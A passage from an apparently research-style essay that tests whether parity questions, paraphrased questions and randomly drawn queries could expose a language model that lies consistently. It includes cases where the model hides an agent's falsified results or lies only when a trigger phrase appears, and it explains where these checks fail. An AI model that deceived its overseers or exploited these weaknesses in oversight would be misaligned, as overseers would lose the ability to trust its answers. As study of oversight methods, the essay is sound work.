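In theory, the method makes it hard for a model to hide a lie about a single fact. If the developer asks about 100,000 facts one at a time, a consistent lie about one of them barely reduces the model's reward. If the developer instead asks parity questions about random subsets of the facts, the same lie reverses the answer whenever the subset contains that fact, which is half the time. A developer who knew that the model was wrong on fewer than a quarter of parity questions could therefore recover every fact on the list, with high probability.

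This is hard to find out. The liar's answers to parity questions are exactly those an honest model would give if that one fact were different, so the recovery procedure returns the lie every time, and comparing the answers with one another cannot expose it. The developer has to know the right answer to some parity question that contains the fact. If the rest of S is already settled, working out that answer is equivalent to settling the fact.

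The list also has to be fixed in advance. Adding a fact doubles the number of possible questions, and all the added questions contain the new fact, so an error rate measured on the old list does not cover them. A much smaller set of questions would not work either. Trevisan reports a theorem that any code read with two yes/no queries in this way needs a number of possible queries that grows exponentially with m. A list of 100 facts has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, so a developer could only test a sample of them.

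### The cost of answering and grading

Parity questions are much harder than the facts they contain. Suppose a model judges each fact separately, with an independent 1% chance of error on each. *On Yao's XOR-Lemma* (Goldreich, Nisan and Wigderson, 1995) measures success by correlation, the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one. For a single fact, this is 0.98. The model gets the parity right when it makes an even number of errors, so the correlations multiply. For 100 facts the correlation is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.133, and the accuracy is (1 + 0.133)/2, or about 56.6%.

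| Facts in S | Accuracy of a model that errs on 1% of single facts | Error rate per fact needed for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 68.2% | 0.020% |
| 100 | 56.6% | 0.010% |
| 200 | 50.9% | 0.005% |

A random subset contains only about half of the list, which helps a little. Averaged over all subsets of a list of m facts, the correlation is 0.99^m, and the error rate stays below a quarter only for lists of up to 68 facts. On a list of 200, the average accuracy is 56.7%. Trevisan also gives a bound for this range, which implies that at most 55 complete sets of truth values could agree with the model's answers that often. The overseer would still need another way to choose among them.

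A model's errors on different facts are not fully independent. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that when one prompt asked for five facts, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first to 30.1% on the fifth. Errors also clustered, with accuracy rising from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row. Clustering can make parity questions easier. If all of a model's errors fell in a tenth of the questions, where it got one fact in ten wrong, it would still err on 1% of facts overall but answer about 95% of 100-fact parity questions correctly.

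Whether the errors persist matters more. Repeating the direct question already handles errors that change each time it is asked, so parities aren't needed for those. If a model is consistently wrong about even one fact on the list but otherwise computes parities correctly, half of its answers are wrong and the method fails.

In general, a model can sometimes find the parity without settling every fact. By Yao's XOR lemma, if small circuits can predict a function only weakly, their correlation with the parity of k independent copies falls roughly as the k-th power. Circuits can still do better than answering each copy separately and combining the results, contrary to the natural explanation for this decline. Viola (2026) proves this in *Revisiting the XOR lemma* by constructing functions for which a simple formula predicts the parity of two copies better than separate answers would allow.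 As a simple illustration, if both copies receive the same input, the parity is even whatever the answer. But Viola's functions are specially built, the advantage over guessing is minute, and there is no obvious equivalent for a list of unrelated facts.

*A Strong XOR Lemma for Randomized Query Complexity* (Brody, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measures algorithms by how much of their input they read. It proves that, up to a constant factor, finding the parity of k instances with error ε requires reading k times as much input as solving one instance with error ε/k. The algorithm has to solve every instance, and more reliably than it would need to for one alone.

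Parity is hard for transformers even when the input is a plain string of zeros and ones, because changing any single bit changes the answer. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that a transformer can compute parity with two layers but not with one. A chain of thought makes the task easier. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a bound on the error in learning parity that grows exponentially with input length if the model answers at once, but only linearly if it writes out intermediate steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that in a simplified transformer, where each attention head looks at only one position at a time, the chain needed for parity must grow at least in proportion to the input length.

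If facts replace the bits, the model must first work out whether each fact is true, so a reliable answer would probably come with a written verdict on every fact in S. An overseer could read those verdicts directly, but they would include the consistent lie.

Grading answers directly takes no less work, because the developer must settle every fact in S. For 100 facts, getting 99% of the marks right requires an error rate of at most about one in 10,000 per fact. Ready-made lists exist, such as the pool of 43,019 statements, 21,525 of them true, in *Encyclo-K* (2025), a benchmark that composes its questions from single statements. The statements average 334 tokens (word fragments), so a question about 100 of them would be about 33,000 tokens long. Developers could use such a pool to test how well models handle parity questions, but its answers are already known, and oversight is needed for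 facts that nobody has settled.

Debate could reduce the judge's work. Two debaters who disagree about the parity of 100 facts must also disagree about the parity of the first fifty or of the last fifty. Repeating this halving at most seven times leaves a single disputed fact, which is all the judge has to settle. However, an honest debater who errs independently on 1% of facts gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. The rest of the time, a skilful opponent can steer the dispute to a fact that the honest debater has wrong. The judge must also be able to settle whichever fact comes up, as in a debate about that fact alone.

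People make mistakes with joined statements even when they know both answers. Survey researchers use such questions to protect respondents, in a method called the crosswise model. *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) pairs, for example, "I have consumed cocaine" with "I was born in November or December". Respondents say either that exactly one statement is true or that both or neither are. The interviewer doesn't know anyone's birthday, so can't tell for certain whether any individual has used cocaine, but can estimate how common cocaine use is from the responses and the known distribution of birthdays. The exclusive or hides the respondent's answer from the interviewer, whereas oversight needs to hide from the model which fact the question is meant to check.

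Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tried the method on traits that almost nobody in their sample of 1,685 people had. It estimated that 8% had received a donor organ and 5% had had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, while direct questions gave about zero for both. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, so they could produce the whole 8% if 16% of respondents had answered at random. In studies cited by Meisters and colleagues, between 2% and 19% of respondents admitted doing so. Höglinger and Diekmann, however, found no single cause. The experiment by Meisters and colleagues supports the method overall and rules out random answering as the main explanation for its results. Even so, an error rate of a few per cent on two statements about oneself gives little reason to expect that people could reliably judge the parity of a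 hundred statements.

### Concatenation, grammar and meaning

Language has other algebraic operations besides exclusive or. The simplest is concatenation, which puts one string of words after another. It is associative, and adding the empty string changes nothing, but it has no inverses. Adding words to "Lima is the capital of Peru" never produces the empty string. The reduction for group products needed inverses to cancel each random element. Mathematicians can supply them by inventing an "anti-letter" for every letter, but the resulting group is infinite and most of its elements are not language. Even then, the truth value of a combined string could not be worked out from the truth values of its parts. "Lima is the capital" has no definite truth value until the next words arrive, and "of Peru" makes it true while "of Chile" makes it false.

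Joachim Lambek's grammars, introduced in 1958, have something closer to cancellation. Each word has a type that specifies what it combines with. An adjective such as "old" has the type n/n because it takes a noun on its right and yields a noun. "Very" has the type (n/n)/(n/n) because it takes an adjective and yields an adjective. A string is a sentence if its types combine to the single type s. The slash behaves only partly like division. If it were division in a group, n/n and the type of "very" would both equal the identity, and the grammar would accept "very book" as a noun. The grammar therefore has to avoid the complete cancellation that a random self-reduction needs.

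The calculation also gives only a grammatical type, not a truth value. "Lima is the capital of Peru" and "Lima is the capital of Chile" both have type s, the type of a sentence, though only the first is true.

Richard Montague's theory, from around 1970, connects grammar with truth. Montague treated syntax as one algebra, whose operations build phrases, and meaning as another, with a matching operation for each. The map from syntax to meaning is a homomorphism, so the meaning of a compound is the matching operation applied to the meanings of its parts. Linearity has the same form, since the value of a sum is the sum of the values. But Montague's map yields meanings, and a sentence's meaning determines only the circumstances in which it would be true. Finding out whether those circumstances hold takes evidence. The truth values of the parts also don't always determine the truth value of the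 whole. For example, "Ann believes that Lima is the capital of Peru" may be true or false whatever the capital is.

The operations also build a whole from its parts, while a recovery rule has to work back from the whole to one part. Suppose "every guest left" is false and "Ben left" is true. Whether Ann left remains open, and further random questions about guests would not settle it unless one of them happened to be about Ann. Exclusive or allows recovery because its result and r together determine p. Most constructions in a language lose some of the information about p. The vectors that language models assign to sentences can be subtracted, but they belong to the model, not the grammar.

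## Rewording a single question

Parity questions are hard to answer because each one mixes the chosen fact with many others. Rewording a single question avoids this mixing. The overseer draws a random paraphrase q of the question x, asks the model q instead of x, and keeps the answer. This is a one-query reduction with the simplest recovery rule, f(x) = f(q).

A paraphrase usually reveals the original question, so rewording could at best serve as a self-corrector, which doesn't have to hide that question. This would work if, for every question, most rewordings kept the right answer and the model answered most of them correctly. Philosophers and linguists have long doubted that rewording preserves meaning. Even if it did, the model could still get every rewording of a question wrong.

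### Whether two sentences can mean exactly the same

Goldwasser and Micali could multiply a candidate by a random square because a short proof guarantees that the product is a quadratic residue exactly when the candidate is. A rewording needs a similar guarantee that q has the same right answer as x. The overseer doesn't know the right answer to x, so can't check this directly. But if q and x had the same meaning, they would have the same answer, even if nobody knew what it was.

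W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that nobody had explained what sameness of meaning is. In a language that only records which things have which properties, two expressions can differ in meaning even if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are an example if every animal with one organ also has the other. Adding "necessarily" to the language makes the swapping test strict enough to separate them, since an animal could have had one organ without the other. But Quine held that we understand this use of "necessarily" only if we already understand what it is for a sentence to be true by its meaning alone, which synonymy was supposed to explain. He did accept one clear case of synonymy, a new abbreviation introduced by explicit definition.

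Nelson Goodman went further in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949). "Centaur" and "unicorn" apply to the same things, namely nothing, but a picture of a centaur is not a picture of a unicorn. Goodman therefore counted two words as synonyms only if their compounds, such as "centaur picture" and "unicorn picture", also apply to the same things, and he argued that no two words pass this test. For example, the phrase "a doctor that is not a physician" is a doctor description but not a physician description, so "doctor description" and "physician description" apply to different things. The same argument works for any pair of words, so Goodman concluded that words can only be more or less alike in meaning.

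H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson answered Quine in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956). They argued that people who have learned to use "means the same as" largely agree about new cases, which would be odd if the phrase marked no real distinction. They also argued that anyone who gives up synonymy has to give up sentence meaning too, because if it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, then two sentences are synonymous when that question has the same true answer for both.

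An overseer only needs two wordings of a question to have the same answer, which is less than Goodman demanded. "Is there a doctor on board?" and "Is there a physician on board?" meet this requirement, even if "doctor" and "physician" behave differently in contrived phrases. Swapping synonyms causes trouble mainly when a question is about words or about what someone thinks. Benson Mates pointed out the difficulty in 1950. Nobody doubts that whoever believes Ann is an eye doctor believes Ann is an eye doctor, but somebody may well doubt that whoever believes Ann is an eye doctor believes Ann is an ophthalmologist. Some oversight questions are of this kind because they are about what an AI agent knew or intended.

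### Approximate paraphrase and how often it fails

Linguists mostly work with a looser notion of paraphrase. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) defines "quasi-paraphrases" as sentences or phrases that convey approximately the same meaning in different words, and lists 25 operations that produce them. Some barely change the meaning, such as turning "Pat loves Chris" into "Chris is loved by Pat". Others change it a good deal, such as turning "Google bought YouTube" into "Google is in talks to buy YouTube", or "around 30 minutes from here" into "32 miles from here". Quasi-paraphrases may be close enough for a search engine, but the two sentences about Google differ on whether the sale has gone through.

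Bhagat and Hovy applied each operation to ten sentences and asked two people whether the results were paraphrases. On average, they accepted 95% of the results for synonyms, 85% for changes between active and passive, and 30% for swapping a machine with the person who operates it ("the pilot took off", "the plane took off"). The percentages are rough because each operation was tested on only ten sentences. The standard for a paraphrase was also loose, so an accepted rewording of a question could still change its answer.

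One of the 25 operations relies on knowledge of the world, as when "the government" becomes "Bush". It accounted for 32% of the changed phrases that Bhagat and Hovy sampled from one of two paraphrase collections. Rewording an oversight question this way is risky because it can change the answer. For example, "Did the agent intend to delete the backup?" and "Did the agent intend to delete the only copy of the results?" can have different answers even if the backup was the only copy.

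In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model reword factual and mathematical questions. They discarded any rewording whose meaning had changed according to either the same model, prompted again, or a separate entailment test. Five people then judged whether the questions in about 1,250 pairs meant exactly the same thing. They agreed with the filter on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but on only 92.4% of pairs of school maths problems. Requiring two different models to approve each rewording raised the maths figure to about 97.7%.

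Researchers can also test rewordings of maths problems by comparing the answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, had a model reword school problems in 11 languages while keeping every number. The same model then gave matching answers to the original and reworded versions in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the language and problem set. In English, the range was 94% to 97%. The model answered each version only once, so some mismatches are probably errors unrelated to the rewording.

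The best result comes from questions with a known logical form. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, generated puzzles about invented creatures from formulas and asked GPT-4o to make the wording more natural. They checked 200 by hand, revising the prompt until every rewording kept its meaning. Even with no failures in a sample of 200, the true failure rate could be up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Most questions also have no formula to check the wording against.

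Models reword text much less reliably when they must make a specific kind of change. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), Chataigner, Ma and colleagues had people judge 4,452 rewordings of short texts about gender identity. Only 62% of one model's synonym swaps were valid, as were only 33% and 39% of the two models' changes between active and passive voice. A valid rewording had to follow the instructions and sound natural as well as keep the meaning, so the share judged invalid overstates how often the meaning changed.

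The judges often disagreed. On synonym swaps, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was only between 0.16 and 0.23, mostly because people differed over what sounds natural. Agreement can be high when the cases are clear. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a similar measure reached 0.92 for whether a rewording kept the sense, on test items with known answers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) told its judges that a rewording of a question must not add, remove or change any key entity, relation, condition or the "answer-bearing intent", which is close to the definition an overseer needs.

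Even careful judges can only apply such a definition case by case. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question that asks which two terms describe weather. One option is "wind direction and amount of erosion", which a model reworded as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The rewording is accurate, but both judges objected that it no longer consists of two terms.

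A majority vote can correct for a failure rate of about 5% if, for every question x, most rewordings work. These measurements don't establish that, because they are all averages over many questions. If one question in twenty loses its meaning in every rewording, the average is still 95%, but voting cannot correct the answer to that question. Failures do seem to cluster in this way. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025), which passes sentences repeatedly through machine translation, notes that some sentences degrade quickly whichever system translates them.

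### Chains of small changes

Exact equivalence is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Approximate equivalence is not transitive, because small differences add up. Under Bhagat and Hovy's list, "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" can be reworded as "Google bought YouTube", which can then be reworded as "Google must buy YouTube". If each rewording may change a number by 5%, fifteen rewordings can double it.

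Random sampling from an equivalence class depends on transitivity, which ensures that each question belongs to exactly one class. Approximate paraphrase doesn't divide questions into classes, because similar questions have overlapping but different sets of near-paraphrases. A class containing everything that a chain of rewordings can reach will include questions with different answers. Allowing only one rewording keeps every query close to the original, so the queries may well share whatever feature of the original wording caused the model's error.

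In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, reword 1,000 English sentences and then reword their own output, for 15 rounds in all. The models soon began to alternate between two versions of each sentence rather than moving ever further from the original. Each text therefore closely resembled the one from two rounds before.

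Wang and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 when each text exactly matches the one two rounds earlier and falls as more characters differ. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and the lowest-scoring model, a version of Llama 3, still scored 0.60. The cycle persisted when they switched between models, varied the prompt at random or raised the temperature (a setting that makes output more random). Prompting for more varied wording and grammar lowered one model's score from 0.80 to 0.67. Picking at random among several candidate rewordings in each round also weakened the cycle, with little loss of meaning.

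If a chain of 15 rewordings alternates between two versions, an overseer gets little more than two different queries. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such repetition is common but not universal. It followed rewordings for 50 rounds, and with random sampling, some chains entered short cycles while others kept drifting.

A text can also lose meaning before it settles. Wang and colleagues checked meaning only by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text. On this measure, similarity to the original dropped in the first round and then changed little. But one of their examples shows how much such a measure can miss. The original, a clumsy paragraph praising Australia, says that goods once made all over the world are now made there. After one rewording, the goods are merely available there. The original also calls Australia "the best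 country in the world", which by the fifth round has become "one of the most remarkable places in the world". Readers of the first and fifth versions would give different answers about where the goods are made and how the writer ranks Australia.

This drift tends to go in particular directions. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that texts passed repeatedly through AI models lost detail quickly and then stabilised, while strong positions became moderate and emotion weakened. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that repeatedly rewording medical texts made more and more statements sound more certain than the source, while the share that became less certain stayed roughly flat. A majority vote cannot correct this, because if most rewordings turn "may cause" into "causes", most of the answers will be to a different question.

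An overseer can avoid the accumulation by rewording the original question each time, but the results then stay close to it. Better paraphrasing models may reduce both problems.

### Errors that follow the meaning

Suppose, then, that paraphrase were perfect. Every question belongs to an equivalence class made up of all its exact rewordings, and the overseer can draw from that class at random. Let w be the weight of the class, the probability that a question from the training distribution falls in it, and let e be the model's overall error rate. The probability that a random question both falls in the class and gets a wrong answer is at most e. Dividing by w gives

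error rate within the class ≤ e/w

Without further information, e/w is the best possible bound, because all of the model's errors may lie in this one class. A majority vote is sure to work only if e/w is below one half. If w is no larger than e, the model can be wrong on every member of the class. The bound also assumes that the overseer draws rewordings in the same proportions as the training distribution. If the overseer favours wordings that were rare in training, the error rate can exceed e/w.

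The bound is very useful for quadratic residues. Let N be 21, the product of 3 and 7. Six numbers pass the quick test: 1, 4 and 16, which are residues, and 5, 17 and 20, which are not. To classify 5, the user multiplies it by a random choice of 1, 4 or 16. The result modulo 21 is equally likely to be 5, 20 or 17, which are all the non-residues that pass the test. For any N that is the product of two different odd primes, each class contains half of the candidates, so w is 1/2. So a program that is wrong on 1% of candidates is wrong on at most 2% of either class, and a simple vote corrects it.

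Because there are only two classes, a program whose answer depends only on the class is always right, is always wrong, or gives the same answer to every input and is wrong half the time. If its error rate is at most 1%, it must therefore be always right.

Graph isomorphism is different, although its rewordings are just as exact. Two graphs (sets of points, some of them joined by links) are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Randomly shuffling the names in both graphs is easy and produces a new question with the same answer, but it only produces renamed copies of the same two graphs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to name 20 points, and about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ graphs on 20 named points. Two random graphs of this size are therefore almost never isomorphic, and a program that always answers "no" is wrong on fewer than one random pair in 10³⁸. The program is still wrong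 on every isomorphic pair, and shuffling doesn't help because it always turns an isomorphic pair into another isomorphic pair.

Shuffling can still expose such a program, as Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan showed in 1989. When the program answers "no", the user tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, shuffles its names, and asks whether the result is isomorphic to the first graph. If the original answer was right, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the coin picked the first graph. If the two graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled copy gives no information about the coin toss, so the program's answer disagrees with the toss half the time. The test proves that a program is faulty but doesn't repair it. It also works only because the question is about equivalence. Rewording "Did the agent falsify its results?" gives the user no hidden coin toss to check the answer against.

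Paraphrase resembles graph isomorphism but has far more than two classes. Suppose the training distribution covers a million different questions, all equally common, each with many wordings. Then w is one in a million, and an error rate of 1% gives a bound of 10,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Even with an error rate of one in 100,000, the model could be wrong on every wording of ten questions. A vote would be safe only if e were below one in two million. The developer would then already know that the model was right on at least one wording of every question, which is most of what the rewording was meant to establish.

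False beliefs and deliberate lies are likely to produce errors that persist when a question is reworded. If a model's answer depends only on what the question means, every rewording gets the same answer, so asking many versions reveals no more than asking one. A model that has learned that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will affirm it however the question is phrased. Rewording also fails to expose a model that conceals an agent's falsified results whenever it recognises a question about them.

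Faghih and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that many errors persist when a question is reworded. Models often changed their answers with the wording, but GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% with a majority vote over rewordings. The questions it didn't answer correctly include those it declined to answer as well as those it got wrong.

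Rewording helps against errors tied to particular words. If a model lies only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and few rewordings contain it, a vote across rewordings will recover the honest answer. Developers could try to cover other errors by making w larger, for example by training and testing the model on a distribution in which half the questions are rewordings of the one that matters. But to measure the error rate on those rewordings, they would need to know the right answer to that question.

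The overseer could also enlarge the class, for instance by asking half the time whether the statement is false and reversing the answer. For quadratic residues, the corresponding step (multiplying by a known non-residue) merges the two classes into one. For a question in English, it only joins the question to its negation, which raises w from one in a million to two in a million if the negation was equally common in training. A model that lies consistently will answer both versions wrongly. Translating the question into other languages has the same limitation, because every version is still about the same fact. To give the model queries from a substantial part of its training distribution, the overseer has to ask about other facts, and the answers to those questions will not in general be the answer to x.

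## Drawing a random question and staying within the training distribution

An overseer who asks about other facts needs a way to choose those questions. For multiplication modulo 101, picking a random number from 0 to 100 was enough. Before anyone can pick a random question in English, someone must decide what the possible questions are and how likely each one should be.

### What a uniformly random question would be

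Questions have no maximum length, so there is no uniform distribution over all of them, just as there is none over the whole numbers. A length limit makes the set finite but not much easier to sample. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 3.7 × 10⁷¹ strings of 50 characters. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter. Even the higher figure implies that only about 4 × 10¹⁹ of these strings have any real chance of appearing in English text. Drawing strings at random and discarding the gibberish would take around 10⁵² draws to produce one piece of ordinary English, and it would probably not be a question.

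Deciding which strings to keep takes judgement. "When did the king of Switzerland abdicate?" is grammatical, but Switzerland has no king. "Was it ready by Tuesday?" can be answered only if the conversation makes clear what "it" is. People will disagree about whether such strings belong in the set, and each version of the set has a different uniform distribution.

Even if they agreed, they would still have to decide what to count. If they count strings, a fact with a thousand wordings gets a thousand times the weight of a fact with one. Long strings also far outnumber short ones. Of all strings of up to 50 characters, 96% have exactly 50. If they count facts instead, they need to know when two questions ask about the same fact, which brings back the difficulties with paraphrase.

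A formal grammar avoids most of this. Suppose a phrase for a person is "Ann", "Ben", "the mother of" followed by a phrase, or "the older of" followed by two phrases joined by "and", and every question has the form "Is [phrase] left-handed?". Two phrases use neither "the mother of" nor "the older of", six use one of them once, and 30 use them twice in total. Of those 30, six begin with "the mother of" and 24 with "the older of". To draw one of the 30 uniformly, a program starts with "the mother of" with probability 6/30 and makes each later choice in proportion to the counts. If it made the first choice with a fair coin instead, each phrase beginning with "the mother of" would be four times as likely as each of the others.

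Timothy Hickey and Jacques Cohen described this kind of sampling in 1983 for context-free grammars, in which each rule applies regardless of the surrounding words. The result is uniform only if each string has a single grammatical analysis, and many English sentences have more than one. "Did the agent email the user with the log?" has two, depending on who or what has the log, so the program would draw it twice as often as it should. Grammars also generate questions that nobody would ask, such as whether the older of Ann and Ann is left-handed.

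A random self-reduction does not need uniform queries, as long as each query has the same distribution for every x. The overseer could therefore draw r from any fixed collection, such as last month's questions from users. But the other query combines r with x, and in a finite group the distribution of x + r depends on x unless r is uniform. If adding x never changed the probabilities, any element z would be as likely as z + x for every x, and therefore as likely as every other element of the group. Some numerical data allow other ways of drawing linked queries that each follow the data's distribution, but those methods also do arithmetic on the inputs.

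### Language models as a source of questions

The easiest way to get varied questions in fluent English is to have a language model invent them, but models tend to give similar responses each time they receive the same prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts based on real users' requests. It measured how similar the responses were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is between 0.1 and 0.2 for unrelated responses. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to one prompt was above 0.8. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page.

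Those prompts asked for things like mottos and metaphors. Invented questions may be more varied, so applying the result to them is an inference.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it looks. They paired responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so models do converge, but less than the comparison with unrelated responses suggests.

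Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. Among the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. Across twelve topics, asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled the number of dimensions the embeddings spread over. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. People's answers might be no more varied, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and neither study has a human baseline.

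Suppose a question generator were that predictable and produced one particular statement as r 85% of the time. Even if the overseer had a normal form that hid the wording of x, anyone who saw the query x ⊕ r could assume r was that statement and work out x, and would be right 85% of the time. Repetition would not help much either, because the model would receive the same two queries in 85% of runs. If it were consistently wrong about one of them, the majority vote would be wrong too.

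The overseer can reduce this problem by using outside randomness, for example by rolling dice to pick an encyclopedia article and asking the model for a question about it. The questions will then vary as much as the encyclopedia does. But the developer measured the model's error rate on a different set of questions, and the encyclopedia questions may be harder.

### How much a change of distribution costs

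If the queries don't follow the distribution on which the developer measured the error rate e, a weaker form of the error bound may still hold. The standard condition for this in average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on typical inputs, is that no input is much more likely under the reduction than under the distribution on which the algorithm works well. The second distribution is then said to dominate the first. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) traces this condition to Leonid Levin.

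Let D(y) be the probability of question y in training, and Q(y) the probability that the reduction sends y as a particular query. Suppose that Q(y) ≤ c·D(y) for every question y. Let B be the set of questions that the model gets wrong, so that D(B) = e. Adding up the inequality over all the questions in B gives

Q(B) ≤ c·D(B) = ce

One run with k queries fails with probability at most kce, by the union bound. The following figures are for three queries and an error rate of 1%. The last column gives the number of runs that is enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to reduce the chance of a wrong majority to one in a million.

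| c | Bound on the failure of one run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 32 |
| 5 | 15% | 57 |
| 10 | 30% | 173 |
| 15 | 45% | 2,764 |
| 20 | 60% | no guarantee |

Bogdanov and Trevisan let c grow polynomially with the length of the input. This is reasonable for an algorithm that a user can make as accurate as necessary by running it longer. A trained model has a fixed error rate. If that rate is 1% and the reduction makes three queries, c has to stay below 16.7 however long the questions are.

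The bound for rewordings is a special case of the bound ce. Suppose the overseer draws from an equivalence class that has weight w in training, with wordings in the same proportions as in training. Each wording is then 1/w times as likely to be drawn as it was in training, so c is 1/w and ce equals the earlier bound, e/w.

How the overseer draws r can make a large difference to c. Suppose a program multiplies by 7 modulo 101, and the developer measured a 1% error rate on the numbers people ask about, half of them spread evenly over 0 to 9 and half over 10 to 100. If r is uniform, both queries are uniform. Each number from 10 to 100 is then 1.8 times as likely as in training, so c is 1.8 and a run fails at most 3.6% of the time.

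Drawing r from the training distribution raises the bound for the whole run to about 10% when x = 50. The query r has c = 1, but the query x + r falls between 50 and 59 half the time, and only about 5.5% of the training questions lie in that range, so its c is 9.1.

Another bound uses the total variation distance between Q and D, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of questions. B is one such set, so the error rate on each query is at most e plus this distance. This bound is better than domination when a reduction sends mostly ordinary questions and occasionally an entirely new one. If 5% of queries never occurred in training and the rest follow the training distribution, no finite c exists, but the distance is only 0.05. With e = 1%, each query is then answered wrongly at most 6% of the time, and a run with three queries fails at most 18%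 of the time. For the multiplication program with uniform queries, the distance is 0.40, so the bound is 41% per query, far worse than the 1.8% from domination.

The two bounds can also be combined: for any c, the error rate is at most ce plus the probability of sending a query that is more than c times as likely as it was in training.

For natural language, that added probability may be close to 1. Most questions of more than a few dozen words have never appeared before in exactly those words, so nobody can estimate their probability in training by counting. Parity questions about long lists of facts are probably so rare in ordinary use that c would be enormous or infinite. Ordinary tests would not reveal a problem with them. If a developer tests a model on a million training questions and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that e is below about three in a million. But if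 parity questions make up less than that share of training, the model could still have any error rate on them.

Adding the reduction's queries to the training distribution would bring back the cost of grading them.

An infinite c removes the guarantee, but the model may still do well on questions it has never seen. The bound also compares how common exact wordings are. If a model's answers depended only on meaning, the developer could compare how common each meaning was instead, and a new wording of a common question would be harmless. Experiments are needed to determine how far real models' answers depend only on meaning.

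### What rewording does to accuracy

Early evidence suggested that unusual text was a serious problem for language models. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely piece of English, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both. They later tested o1, an early reasoning model, which did much better overall but was still more accurate on likely text.

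Natural rewordings do much less damage on average. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. They kept only rewordings that shared less than 80% of their words with the original, and turned off random sampling so that any change in the answer came from the wording. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points and never by more than 7.3. On school maths problems, GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%, as if c were about 1.7. This increase may overstate the effect of wording, because some rewordings that passed the filter changed the question.

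Grades for individual questions were less stable. Faghih and colleagues graded each factual answer as right, wrong or not attempted, and compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all wordings. For GPT-4.1, these differed on 14% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA and on 3% of the school maths problems. For the smallest models, they differed on up to 23%. One small Qwen 3 model had the same accuracy with the original wording as with a majority vote, even though the grades differed on 23% of questions, because its gains on some questions cancelled its losses on others.

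Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have overstated models' sensitivity to wording because of how they score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions but leaving the questions unchanged. On one set of science questions, scoring based on the probabilities of the answer options gave Gemma 2, a small Google model, accuracies from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, Gemma 2 scored about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The ranking of the four open models also stayed nearly the same across versions with the judge model, but changed a great deal with probability-based scoring.

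This convincingly explains the largest swings, but some instability remains under careful grading. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 versions, and only 52% did on a set of graduate-level science questions. This agrees with Faghih and colleagues' finding that averages can stay steady while many individual answers change. Such changes are fairly benign for an overseer, who can often correct them with a majority vote.

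Writing out the reasoning seems to help models solve reworded questions. Liu and colleagues reworded school maths problems that a model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. Still without written reasoning, the largest of their three main models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 81% of the reworded English problems in at least one of ten attempts. With written reasoning, it solved 99%. Some of the drop to 81% may be unrelated to the rewording, since the model may have solved some of the originals by luck.

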